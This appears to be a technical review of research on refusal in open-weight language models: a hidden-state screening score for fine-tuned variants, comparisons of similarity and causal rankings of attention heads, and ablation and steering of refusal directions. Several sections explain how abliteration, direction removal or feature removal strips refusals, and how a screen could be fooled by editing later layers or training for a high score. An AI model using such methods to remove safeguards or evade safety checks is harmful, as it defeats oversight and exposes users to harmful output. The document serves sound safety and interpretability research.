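Anyone can download an open-weight model, retrain it and publish the result, so a popular model soon has hundreds of variants. The usual way to check whether a variant still refuses is to give it a few hundred harmful requests and have a judge model classify the replies. The share of requests it complies with is its attack success rate (ASR). *RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the Refusal Alignment Score instead, which needs only the variant's hidden states for 22 prompts and no replies.

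The score starts from a reference model, the official chat version of a model family. At each layer $l$, Huang and colleagues compute a difference-of-means direction $r_l$ from 11 unsafe prompts and 11 safe ones. They do not test these directions causally or assume that the directions isolate refusal from the recognition of harm. They then manually choose a window $W$ of consecutive layers where safe and unsafe prompts are well separated, such as layers 22 to 30 for Llama.

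Next they run a variant $M$ on the unsafe prompts $U$ and measure how closely its states point along the reference model's directions:

$$\mathrm{UnsafeScore}(M) = \frac{1}{|W|\,|U|}\sum_{l\in W}\sum_{u\in U}\cos\big(h_l^M(u),\, r_l\big)$$

In the toy model, where $r = (0, 2)$, the harmful prompts (4, 1) and (−4, 1) each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{17}$, or about 0.24, with $r$. Huang and colleagues repeat the measurement on 11 jailbreak prompts, which put the same harmful requests in a misleading frame, and average the two results. The variant's drop, $d(M)$, is the reference model's average minus the variant's.

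A drop of 0.1 may mean little in one family and a lot in another, so the score needs calibration on models whose ASR is already known. Huang and colleagues used seven such models for Llama and five each for Gemma and Qwen. They divide each drop by $b$, the median drop among the family's calibration models with an ASR of at least 80%. They also multiply it by $\gamma$, which is larger in families where a given drop goes with a larger rise in ASR. The final formula turns the result into a score from 0 to 100:

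$$\mathrm{RAS}(M) = \frac{100}{1+\exp\left[5\left(\gamma\, d(M)/b - 0.75\right)\right]}$$

One deliberately weakened Llama model has an average alignment of −0.116, which is 0.354 below the reference model's 0.238. With $b = 0.378$ and $\gamma = 0.971$, its score is 31.

### The test on 18 variants

Huang and colleagues tested the score on 18 variants held out from calibration, six each from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B. They compared it with 100 × (1 − ASR), measured on a separate set of harmful requests. Pearson's correlation was 0.934 and Spearman's was 0.851. The score correctly ordered 127 of the 153 pairs of variants (83.0%), compared with about half expected by chance. It was more accurate within model families (40 of 45 pairs) than between them (87 of 108).

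The Llama reference model's directions did not depend much on the choice of prompts. Huang and colleagues wrote four more sets of 33 prompts and derived the directions from each. The mean cosine between directions from different sets was 0.939, and the least similar pair of sets had a mean of 0.888. They did not repeat this check for Gemma or Qwen, and the results don't show that other prompts would rank the variants in the same order.

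In a further experiment, they removed more and more of the directions that separate safe from unsafe prompts from the Llama reference model's weights, over twelve stages. Its alignment on unsafe prompts fell at every stage, from 0.283 to −0.153, and its ASR rose at every stage, from 10.6% to 90.3%. The fall in alignment is expected, because the edit removes roughly what the score measures. The rise in ASR shows that refusal in this model depends on something in the removed material, since the judge counted only replies that helped with the request and broken text would not have raised it. But the edit affected every layer and several directions at once, so the result does not show whether refusal depends on the specific directions used for scoring.

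The choice of variants probably raised the correlation. Eight of the 18 have "abliterated", "heretic" or "uncensored" in their names, which publishers use for models with weakened refusals. Abliteration deliberately weakens the representations associated with refusal, so an abliterated model should get a low score almost automatically. A test set with one group of heavily weakened models and another of mostly intact ones can also produce a high Pearson correlation even if the order within each group is poor. Gemma may be an example. Its Pearson correlation is 0.994, yet three of its 15 pairs are in the wrong order, and the 95% confidence interval for its Spearman correlation runs from 0 to 1. One Qwen variant also shares its name with a calibration model. Huang and colleagues state that the calibration and test models do not overlap, but their list of test models omits that variant's publisher.

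### Variants whose score and behaviour disagree

The calibration models include some clear exceptions, as their measured alignment and ASR show:

| Model | Alignment on unsafe prompts | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama reference | 0.283 | 10.6% |
| Llama Nemotron-Nano | 0.074 | 28.1% |
| Llama Lexi-Uncensored-V2 | 0.064 | 93.9% |
| Llama Uncensored (Rupesh2) | −0.074 | 63.3% |
| Llama abliterated | −0.155 | 93.3% |
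| Gemma reference | 0.037 | 23.0% |
| Gemma opus-reasoning-distill | −0.026 | 7.6% |

Lexi-Uncensored-V2 has almost the same alignment as Nemotron-Nano but complies with more than three times as many harmful requests. It complies about as often as the abliterated model, whose alignment is far lower. Applying the formula to Lexi's figures gives a score of about 68, although it refuses only about 6% of the requests. Similarly, an "uncensored" Qwen model keeps more alignment than an abliterated one but complies slightly more often. Retraining a model to comply may leave more of the geometry in place than abliteration does, though we cannot tell from the names alone how the publishers made these models.

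The Gemma exception is in the opposite direction. The opus-reasoning-distill model is less aligned with the reference directions than the reference model is, yet it complies a third as often.

One of the 18 test variants, Aion-RP-Llama-3.1-8B, scored much higher than its behaviour warranted. Huang and colleagues suggest that the scoring prompts may have differed too much from the test requests, or that the model may have stopped refusing partway through its replies. Their measurements are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

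They also make clear that the score is not the probability that a model is safe. Every reference model has a drop of zero and therefore scores 97.7, even though the Qwen reference model complies with 23.6% of harmful requests and the Llama one with 10.6%. The score also does not detect whether a model has started refusing harmless requests. Huang and colleagues warn that the directions may become less informative if a variant comes to refuse by a different mechanism.

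### Why a good screen need not measure a cause

These limits don't rule out using the score for screening. Someone with fifty variants to check can score them all and save full testing for the suspicious ones. Once the calibration ASRs were available, scoring five variants was between 3.2 and 80.5 times faster than generating and judging replies, depending on the family. *N-GLARE* (2025) presents another safety measure for the same purpose, computed from hidden states alone. A screen is useful if it is right often enough about the next model, even if it doesn't measure what makes the model refuse.

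Several retrained versions of the toy model might each comply with more harmful prompts than the one before. Retraining may have ended the refusals by changing the second number (a driver), changed that number and the refusals separately (a by-product), or reversed an early decision that controls both (a record). In all three cases, alignment falls as compliance rises, and the correlation across versions could be 0.934 or even perfect.

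Comparing models adds a common cause that is absent when comparing prompts within a single model. Retraining changes many things at once, so any two of them may rise and fall together across variants. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), for example, maps 79 models by how similarly they answer a set of prompts, using their replies rather than their hidden states. Positions on the map correlated with the models' overall attack success rate even when the prompts were harmless. These correlations were measured on the same models used to fit them, so they may overstate how well the method predicts. Still, a model's answer to a harmless question cannot cause it to refuse a harmful request in another conversation, so the two must share an earlier cause, most likely how each model was trained.

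### When the prediction should fail

A screen relies on new models having changed in the same ways as the old ones. The simplest way to break it is to change a model downstream of where the screen measures. For example, reversing the toy model's weights makes it answer harmful prompts without changing its alignment. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) reports a real example among the public variants of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. One publisher had tried to remove the model's refusals by altering only layers 48 to 63. Han and Takahashi compared refusal directions at layer 28, where nothing had changed, and found a cosine of 1.00. The Refusal Alignment Score can miss similar changes, because it doesn't measure layers after its window or anything that happens once the reply begins.

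Han and Takahashi also examined whether how far the refusal direction turns predicts damage in general. Unlike Huang and colleagues, they derived a new direction from each of 20 variants and took its cosine with the original model's. They compared the cosine with an average of four outcomes: compliance with harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, refusal of harmless requests, and general ability. The rank correlation was no stronger than about 0.3, positive or negative, and they concluded that such figures "do not support a deployment gate".

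That average mixes refusal with much else, so the weak result may understate how well the geometry predicts refusal. The safety scores in their tables allow a narrower comparison for the smaller models. Among eight variants of Llama-3.2-1B, the Spearman correlation between the cosine and the loss of safety is about −0.8, meaning that models whose direction had turned more tended to have lost more safety. Among four variants of Qwen3-1.7B, the correlation is +0.8, which is the opposite pattern. Four models are far too few to show a trend, but a screen calibrated on the Llama variants would have ranked these four in nearly the reverse of the correct order.

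Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, varied the kind of change under controlled conditions. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. In some runs they mixed in example replies, both refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. In others they used the same examples but trained the model to reproduce the original model's output scores on them. They then measured how far the refusal direction had turned from its original position (a cosine of 1 means not at all) and how often the model complied with 240 harmful requests:

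| Further training | Mistral cosine | Mistral ASR | Llama cosine | Llama ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 52.1% | 1.000 | 5.8% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Tasks and example replies | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
| Tasks and original output scores | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |

In Mistral, training on the tasks alone turned the refusal direction almost as much as training with example replies, but the first model complied with 70% of harmful requests and the second with 1%. Someone who calibrated a screen on task-only training would therefore have taken a turned direction as a sign of danger and flagged the safest model in the table. The model that kept its direction best also kept most of its original compliance. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado conclude that preserving the direction is "not a reliable proxy for behavioral safety". They did not test the Refusal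 Alignment Score, which might have ranked these models better because it measures where a variant's states lie along a fixed reference direction.

In a more drastic case, the reward-trained models in *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) no longer refuse, yet they remain similar to the original model as measured by CKA and RSA.

Prediction can also fail once people act on the score. A publisher that trains many variants and releases the one with the highest score will tend to pick models like Lexi-Uncensored-V2, whose scores are better than their behaviour warrants. Training a model directly for a high score would be worse. Multiplying the toy model's second number by 10 changed none of its replies but raised the harmful prompts' cosine with the reference direction from 0.24 to 0.93. The toy model's refusals do depend on that number, so even a measure of a real cause can stop predicting behaviour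 once people select for it. Huang and colleagues note that their 18 variants do not cover deliberate evasion.

### The clearest layer and the useful layer

To explain a refusal, and not only predict it, researchers must first decide where in the network to look. *Question, Then Affirm* shows that a natural choice, the layer where the groups of prompts lie furthest apart, can do little to narrow the search.

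The study used 108 matched sets of prompts and an open model with 64 layers. Each set presented one proposition as a statement, as a question, and as a question followed by "Yes." The model refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the reaffirmed questions, even though it interpreted the reaffirmed version as endorsing the claim. At every layer, including layer 1, a classifier that assigned each new prompt to the form with the nearest average state was right for at least 323 of the 324 prompts. This early separation is expected because the forms differ in punctuation and wording.

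Predicting refusal was harder. The AUROC for refusal along a difference-of-means direction, computed at each layer, first exceeded 0.95 at layer 31 and reached 0.996 to 0.998 at layers 50 to 55. Given the three refusal rates, knowing only each prompt's form allows an AUROC of only about 0.65. The perfect geometry at layer 1 therefore mostly reflects something other than refusal.

Even a layer whose state predicts refusal well may be a poor place to intervene. In a second experiment, the researchers returned to the 13 cases described earlier, in which the model refused only the outright statement. They ran the reaffirmed question, replaced the states at its last two token positions with those from the statement, and measured how much of the difference in the model's scores for its first output token disappeared. Up to layer 24, at most 3% disappeared in the median case. At layer 33, just after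 refusal had become highly predictable, the figure was 13%. It rose to 40% at layer 37 and 60% at layer 48, then levelled off at 87% to 89% from layer 51 to layer 60.

The model may still use the information at layer 33, even though replacing the states there had a weak effect. The experiment changed only the last two positions, so traces of the question remained at earlier tokens. The sweep also covered few cases, though 14 more gave similar results, and it measured only the first token of the reply. But it separates three things that a single plot of hidden states would not distinguish: the form of the prompt is visible from layer 1, refusal is predictable from about layer 31, and replacing the last two states has most of its effect only from about layer 50.

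The researchers had chosen layer 52 for their main experiments by testing interventions on a separate set of prompts. They could not have chosen it from the geometry, since the three forms were about as well separated there as at neighbouring layers. They also could not simply have picked the layer with the largest effect. Replacing the states at layer 64 removes the whole difference because the model computes its first output token directly from the last of those states.

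## Experiments that rank components by similarity and by causal effect

If a clear similarity structure showed what a model depends on, changing the parts that display it most clearly should also have the largest effects. Researchers can check this by scoring each part for similarity and for causal effect, then comparing the two rankings. The studies that do this examine word relations, abstract patterns, numbers and images. None concerns refusal, so they can only suggest by analogy how far to trust an inference from a similarity structure to what the model uses.

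### Two scores for one attention head

Most of these experiments score attention heads. An attention block contains many heads that run in parallel, and each head adds its own vector to the residual stream. Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 heads in 80 layers.

Opiełka and colleagues tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on seven relations between words, such as antonym, synonym, and cause and effect. They presented each relation as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They used 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total. Each prompt gives a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one, so the model has to infer the relation.

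For the similarity score, they compute the cosine between a head's outputs for each pair of prompts. They take Spearman's rank correlation between these 550,725 cosines and a table that has 1 for pairs with the same relation and 0 for the rest. A head scores well if its outputs for antonym prompts resemble each other in every format and differ from its outputs for the other relations. The score therefore measures stability across wording and format, one kind of stability that people cite for harm representations.

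The causal score comes from activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with a value from another run. For a prompt with the examples hot → cold and big → small, followed by "clean", the right answer is "dirty". Opiełka and colleagues scramble the examples into house → cold and eagle → small, which leaves little indication that the answer should be an antonym. On this scrambled prompt, they replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and record how much the probability of the right answer rises. This rise is the indirect effect defined earlier, with its sign reversed. They average it over prompts, relations and formats. A high score means that the head's output partly restores the task by itself. The score does not measure how much performance would drop without that head.

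### Function vectors and concept vectors

The two scores pick out mostly different heads. If the rankings were unrelated, two sets of $K$ heads from a model with $N$ heads would share $K^2/N$ on average, which gives the chance figures below:

| Model | Shared in top 20 | Chance | Shared in top 100 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.4 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0.1 | 6 | 2.0 |
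| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 0.5 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1 | 0.1 | 13 | 2.0 |

Using RSA to find the 20 most influential heads would miss at least 16 of them in every model. The two rankings are still related, since their top 100 heads overlap about three to seven times as much as chance predicts. Part of this overlap may arise because heads that rank high on either measure tend to lie in similar layers. The top 100 is also a loose standard for causal importance, because only a few heads have a measurable patching effect.

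Opiełka and colleagues sum the outputs of the top causal heads to get a *function vector*, a term from earlier work on in-context learning, and the outputs of the top RSA heads to get a *concept vector*. For the same relation, the function vector from open-ended prompts is nearly perpendicular to the one from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors are more similar across formats, though they still carry some information about the format.

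An example helps explain why the rankings differ. Suppose a head writes (1, 0) for a harmful English prompt and (−1, 0) for a harmless one, but (0, 1) and (0, −1) for their French translations. Its output separates harmful from harmless prompts perfectly in each language, and a later layer that adds the two numbers could use it to refuse correctly every time, but its RSA score for harm is 0.5. A head that writes (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in both languages scores 1, even if no later layer uses its output. Ranking by stability can therefore place a head that has no effect on refusals above one that they depend on entirely.

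Patching between prompts of the same format might favour heads tied to that format. Opiełka and colleagues checked this in Llama 3.1 70B by inserting outputs from one format into another, in all six combinations. Each combination's top five heads included between one and four of the original top five causal heads and none of the top five RSA heads. The two tests that inserted open-ended outputs into multiple-choice prompts add little evidence, because no head raised the answer's probability by more than 0.02.

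The steering experiments give the RSA heads a larger role. Each test prompt mixes three examples of one relation with two of English-to-French translation, and the model tends to carry on translating. Opiełka and colleagues then add a function vector or a concept vector to push it towards the first relation. When the vector comes from open-ended English prompts, the format of the test, function vectors usually have the stronger effect. When it comes from another format, concept vectors have a more consistent one. For a prompt that ends with "salty", Llama 3.1 70B initially gives the English antonym "sweet" a probability of 2%. The tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points, were these:

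| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su", a French word fragment, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

This is a single query, and the researchers had tuned the strength of the intervention and the number of heads on antonym prompts. The tuned vectors contain only one to five heads, depending on the model. The results across relations show the same pattern, but the gains from concept vectors are generally smaller.

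Concept vectors have almost no effect when a prompt contains no examples of the relation. They seem able to strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests, but not to introduce a new one. Patching into a scrambled prompt tests whether a head can introduce a task, which may be why the RSA heads score so poorly there. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the RSA heads might detect the relation while the causal heads carry it out, or that the RSA heads might form a backup route. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, and patching one head at a time would be a poor way to find a backup.

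### Heads that resemble the human brain

In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) removed attention heads from 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters to test what the models lost without them. The models had to complete abstract sequences such as AAABAAA, where B comes next, with words or symbols in place of the letters. People had solved the same eight kinds of pattern, made of icons, while researchers recorded their eye movements and their brain activity by electroencephalography (EEG).

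Each head received three scores. The *brain score* compares a head's distances between the eight patterns with the distances between people's average frontal EEG signals, recorded as their eyes settled on the icons. The *concept score* works like the RSA score above and is higher when a head's outputs for the same pattern are similar across German words, English words and symbols, and across open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The *patching score* estimates how much a head's normal output would help restore the right answer on a scrambled prompt.

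Brain scores and patching scores were almost unrelated. Their rank correlation across heads averaged 0.017 over the 17 models and never exceeded 0.077. Noise lowers that average somewhat, because the brain score rests on only 28 distances and most heads have so little causal effect that their order is partly arbitrary. Pinier and colleagues also estimated patching effects from gradients to save time. In Llama 3.1 70B, where they ran the full procedure as well, the two methods agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads, but their complete rankings correlated at only 0.60. Since even two measurements of the same causal effect differ this much, brain scores can't be expected to correlate perfectly with patching scores, but 0.017 is still far below 0.60.

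The researchers then switched off heads in order of each score, from the highest down, and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy after they had switched off equally many random heads. The losses below are averages over the 17 models, at the point where each average was worst:

| Order of removal | Peak loss beyond random removal | Heads removed at the peak | Models hurt more than by random removal |
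|---|---|---|---|
| Patching score | 42.6 points | 12.5% | 17 of 17 |
| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% | 17 of 17 |
| Brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% | 15 of 17 |

The last column averages over the first 30% of heads removed. The patching score selects heads for their effect on the right answer, so it was likely to do best and is more useful as a benchmark than as a competing score. Removing the heads ranked highest by either similarity score caused more loss than removing heads at random. The peak loss was about half the benchmark's for the concept score and less than a third for the brain score, and both took more removed heads to reach their peaks.

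The random sets had the right number of heads but did not match the layers from which the ranked heads came. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge this, and another of their results suggests that the mismatch matters a lot. Some heads, which they call novelty heads, attend to the symbol that stands out in a sequence, such as the lone B in AAABAAA. In all 17 models, these heads attended to much the same places that people looked at. Yet switching off heads in order of how well they fit this profile hurt performance *less* than random removal over most of the range. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing 800 such heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads lowered it to below 50%.

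That looks like a stable resemblance that the model does not rely on, but the losses of 20.7 and 12.8 points could partly reflect which layers the similarity scores favoured. In a separate experiment on the same model, the researchers chose 130 novelty heads, mostly in the first half of the network, to match the layers of another set as closely as possible. Switching them off lowered accuracy by 15 points, so a head's layer may matter as much as what the head resembles. Removing heads could also understate their importance, because the remaining heads may compensate for them.

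The set to be matched consisted of 130 heads that attend to repeated symbols. Switching these off lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 65.0%. The similarity structure in later concept heads stayed as consistent across formats as before (a correlation of 0.427, against 0.401), and a classifier trained on those heads' outputs still identified the pattern on every trial. It also did so after the removal that lowered accuracy by 15 points. Monitoring the similarity structure would therefore not have revealed that the model was getting more answers wrong.

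### Number boundaries and the layer with the clearest geometry

Layers can be compared in the same way. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) examined how models represent the change from one-digit to two-digit numbers. The study compared each layer's dissimilarity matrix for the numbers 4 to 20 with two hypotheses. In the first, the distance between two numbers depends only on the difference between their logarithms. The second adds a fixed extra distance if only one of the numbers is below 10. The second fitted better in all six models at every main layer tested, from roughly the middle of the network upwards. It did not fit better around 15, where the number of digits stays the same.

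The causal test covered five layers of one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Cacioli trained a probe to tell numbers below 10 from the rest, then added the probe's direction to the hidden states while the model judged which of two numbers was larger. (The paper calls this activation patching, but it is a form of steering.) The model got at least 99.9% of the comparisons right, which left no room to study accuracy, so the outcome was its confidence, measured as the gap between its scores for the two answers. Ten random directions of the same length served as controls:

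| Layer | Size of the change in confidence | Multiple of the change from random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 70 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 44 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 11 |
| 23, near the clearest geometry | 0.058 | 34 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 12 |

The largest effects came from early layers, where the geometry was still forming. Adding the direction raised confidence at layer 5 and lowered it at layer 8. Cacioli concludes that the layer with the most interpretable geometry is not the one that performs the computation. The effect fell about 60-fold from layer 5 to layer 16 according to the text, but about 34-fold according to the figures in the table.

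Cacioli calls the late layers "causally inert", which is too strong, because at layer 23 the probe's direction still changed confidence 34 times as much as a random one did. The late layers may also have shown less effect because of the size of the push. Cacioli scaled it by the length of the probe's weight vector, which tends to be shorter where the two groups of hidden states lie further apart. If the groups are a distance $D$ apart and the probe has to output 0 for one and 1 for the other, its weights need a length of only about $1/D$. A push of that length crosses $1/D^2$ of the gap, which is a quarter when $D$ is 2 but only 1/400 when $D$ is 20. Hidden states usually grow from layer to layer, so the late pushes may have been much weaker relative to the gap. Moving the states by the same fraction of the gap at every layer would be a fairer test.

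Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found a similar contrast for the size of numbers. In Llama, pushing along a magnitude direction changed the model's comparisons 4.1 times as much as a random push at layer 5, but only 1.2 times as much at layer 23, where the RSA score peaked. In Mistral the contrast was slight, with figures of 2.9 and 2.3. The largest effect was a shift of only 2.8 percentage points. Cacioli also notes that the study tested only one direction per layer, and a late layer might use magnitude in a form that pushing along one direction cannot affect. Together, the two studies give reason to doubt that the layer with the clearest similarity structure is a good default for an intervention, but they don't show that models ignore the geometry there.

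### Where similarity and causal effect agree

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, provide a more favourable case. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, showed these models two sample images, each a row of shapes in the same arrangement, such as small, large, small. The models had to choose between a new image with the same arrangement but different objects and one with the same objects in a different arrangement. In the larger models, RSA showed that early layers grouped the images by their objects and later layers by their arrangement.

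Patching gave the same order. In Gemma-4-26B, the head that most strongly favoured the object match was in layer 12, and the head that most strongly favoured the relational match was in layer 28. Switching off the three strongest relational heads reduced the accuracy of the model's direct answers to chance. In other models from three families, the strongest relational head was always in the second half of the network.

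This agreement about depth is compatible with disagreement about heads. Minegishi and colleagues did not rank heads by similarity, so their experiment could not have revealed the mismatch that Opiełka and colleagues found among heads in similar layers. Minegishi and colleagues also patched by swapping outputs between two versions of a question, one with A as the correct letter and one with B. A late head could pass that test by carrying the chosen letter, without representing the arrangement. However, switching off the top relational heads hurt performance on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, more than switching off random heads did.

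An intervention can change both geometry and behaviour without the geometry causing the behaviour. *Representations in Motion* (2026) ranks heads by causal effect and patches up to 30 of them together. The model's answers and a measure of how its hidden states rotate between layers change together, while patching random heads has little effect on either. The paper infers that the two changes have a common cause and does not claim that the rotation drives the answers. In the terms used earlier, the rotation would then be a by-product or a record.

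Similarity is therefore only a weak guide to causal effect. It can suggest a region of the network to search, and heads chosen by similarity tend to matter more than heads chosen at random, with the caveat about layers. It is much less reliable for identifying the particular heads an answer depends on.

### A version of the test for refusal

To run this comparison on refusal, researchers would score every head in a chat model on matched harmful and harmless prompts, in several wordings and languages. Each head's similarity score would be the correlation between its cosines for pairs of prompts and a table that marks which pairs are equally harmful. A second table would mark which pairs the model treats alike, by refusing both or answering both. The prompts would have to include some harmful ones that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses, so that the two tables differ.

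The causal score would be the change in the probability of refusal when researchers replace a head's output on a harmful prompt with its output on the matched harmless prompt. The opposite replacement would test whether the head can produce a refusal. Some heads may affect refusal only in combination, so the researchers would also need to remove progressively larger sets of heads, following the order of each ranking.

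These experiments could use the same kind of random control as *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), which compares candidate refusal heads with the same number of random heads in each layer. The paper selects the candidates by how their attention shifts when a model's reasoning mode is turned off, and shows how removing them changes the model's internal states. To test causal dependence, the experiments would also have to record whether the model refuses.

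Random removal is a less straightforward baseline for refusal than for word puzzles, because gibberish from a damaged chat model can be mistaken for a non-refusal. On puzzles, the damage shows up as lower accuracy. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) scores a head by the damage that removing it does to the task of interest, minus the largest damage it does to any other kind of task. This score would help with refusal because a head that the model needs for all coherent text would score low, even though removing it ends refusals.

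The researchers should also compute each score twice, on separate halves of the prompts, to estimate the highest correlation the noise would allow. If refusals depend on the harm geometry, the heads with the highest harm scores should affect refusal more than random heads from the same layers do. A weak result would not rule out this dependence, because the residual stream adds up the outputs of thousands of heads, and a direction in that sum could control refusal even if no single head contributed much to it.

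## Removing and adding a refusal direction

Because many attention heads may contribute to a refusal direction, researchers often change the residual stream directly. Ablation removes the direction from the hidden states, and steering adds it. Both keep the prompt fixed, as a test of causal dependence requires.

### Both operations on the four prompts

Let $r$ be a refusal direction and $\hat r = r/\lVert r\rVert$ the same direction with length 1. Ablation subtracts from each hidden state $h$ its component along $\hat r$:

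$$h' = h - (\hat r^{\mathsf T}h)\,\hat r$$

The number $\hat r^{\mathsf T}h$ measures how far the state extends along the direction. After the subtraction it is zero for every prompt. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the dose. A positive value pushes states towards the harmful side and a negative value pushes them away from it.

In the toy model $r = (0, 2)$ and $\hat r = (0, 1)$, and the model refuses if the second number is above zero:

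| Prompt | Original state | Direction removed | Direction added ($\alpha = 1$) | Direction subtracted ($\alpha = -1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, harmful | (4, 1), refuses | (4, 0), answers | (4, 3), refuses | (4, −1), answers |
| Chemistry, harmless | (4, −1), answers | (4, 0), answers | (4, 1), refuses | (4, −3), answers |
| Computing, harmful | (−4, 1), refuses | (−4, 0), answers | (−4, 3), refuses | (−4, −1), answers |
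| Computing, harmless | (−4, −1), answers | (−4, 0), answers | (−4, 1), refuses | (−4, −3), answers |

Removing the direction tests whether the model needs it to refuse harmful prompts, while adding it tests whether the direction can make the model refuse harmless ones.

A direction can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the toy model also stores harm in a third number, and refuses if either the second or the third is positive. Setting the second number to zero then doesn't stop any refusals, but adding 2 to it still makes the model refuse harmless prompts.

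### Thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They took harmful instructions from four public collections and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday requests. They used 32 more prompts of each kind to choose among the candidate directions.

They tested how each candidate direction affected refusal and other behaviour, and required it to come from the first 80% of the layers. A direction close to the output may just represent the word that opens a refusal, such as "I". Removing it would stop the model from writing that word but would reveal little about how the model decides to refuse.

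They removed this direction at every layer and token position, but added it at only one layer. The removal result therefore applies to the direction across the whole network, and does not show that refusal depends on the layer the direction came from.

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions, and removing the refusal direction sharply reduced refusals. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that the judge model classified as safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". That reply suggests that the model treated the request as harmful, though it may simply have generated a reason to fit a refusal it had already started.

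To check for general damage, Arditi and colleagues ran standard tests on versions of the models with an equivalent permanent edit. Apart from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, scores fell by less than one percentage point on average, though some fell further. Qwen 7B's score on school mathematics problems, for example, dropped from 48.1% to 41.8%. TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models. The researchers think this may be because its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse.

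Subtracting the direction suppressed refusals about as well as removing it, but disrupted the model's other behavior more. In Llama-3 8B, 1% of replies contained a refusal phrase after either change. The model's prediction error on its own ordinary replies rose from 0.195 to 0.213 after removal and to 0.441 after subtraction. This may be because, as in the toy model, subtraction moves harmful states to where harmless ones normally lie, but also moves harmless states from −1 to −3, where no prompt normally puts them. Arditi and colleagues found a similar shift in Gemma 7B.

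Refusal did not always depend on the direction. Llama-2's default system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's request, tells the model to avoid harmful content. The edited 70-billion-parameter version complied with 62.9% of harmful requests without this prompt, but only 4.4% with it. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the model had lost its trained tendency to refuse but could still follow a written instruction to do so.

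They also looked for the direction in four base models, which have not yet been trained to chat. Harmful prompts aligned with it much more than harmless ones did, much as in the chat models. They describe base models as not refusing harmful requests, and suggest that later training put an existing distinction to a new use. If so, much the same geometry exists before and after refusal comes to depend on it. But in *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that three base models refused 48%, 35% and 16% of harmful queries.

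Later studies have qualified the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. *From Latents to Wires* (2026) applied nearly the same selection rules to two newer models and found that five candidate directions passed in one and three in the other. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), removing the difference-of-means direction from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model raised compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 65%, while removing five directions found by another method raised it to 96%.

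### When removal changes nothing

Refusals can continue after removal even if the model was using what the researcher removed. The toy model with a third number shows how this can happen, and it also happens in trained networks.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task where it must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. A few attention heads normally supply the name. When the researchers removed them, backup heads roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68, and the model's preference for the correct name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, or about 11%. This drop alone would make the main heads seem almost irrelevant.

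The most direct evidence on refusal comes from *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025). They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of many features, most of them zero for any given token. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they searched among features close to the refusal direction for sets whose removal turned a refusal into a harmful reply. They found such sets for 33% of 861 harmful prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features worked for five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama.

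In these sets, 77 of Llama's 110 features and 1,656 of Gemma's 2,538 were not active on the prompts for which they seemed critical. But when Prakash and colleagues left these inactive features out of the removal, successes fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. They conclude that the inactive features switch on when others are removed and keep the refusal going.

Where the features switch on complicates this explanation. In Llama, 74% of them became active on tokens from the system's formatting, and about 97% of those on the marker that opens the text. In a model of this type, the state at the first token cannot depend on anything that comes later, so it is the same for a harmful request as for a harmless one. A feature that switches on there is responding to the intervention, not to harm in the prompt. It may still help sustain refusals, but it isn't a backup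 harm detector. In Gemma, the activity was more widely spread, and forcing the features on made the model call meditation harmful and, at higher values, refuse to discuss it. The same test in Llama produced garbled text containing the word "no".

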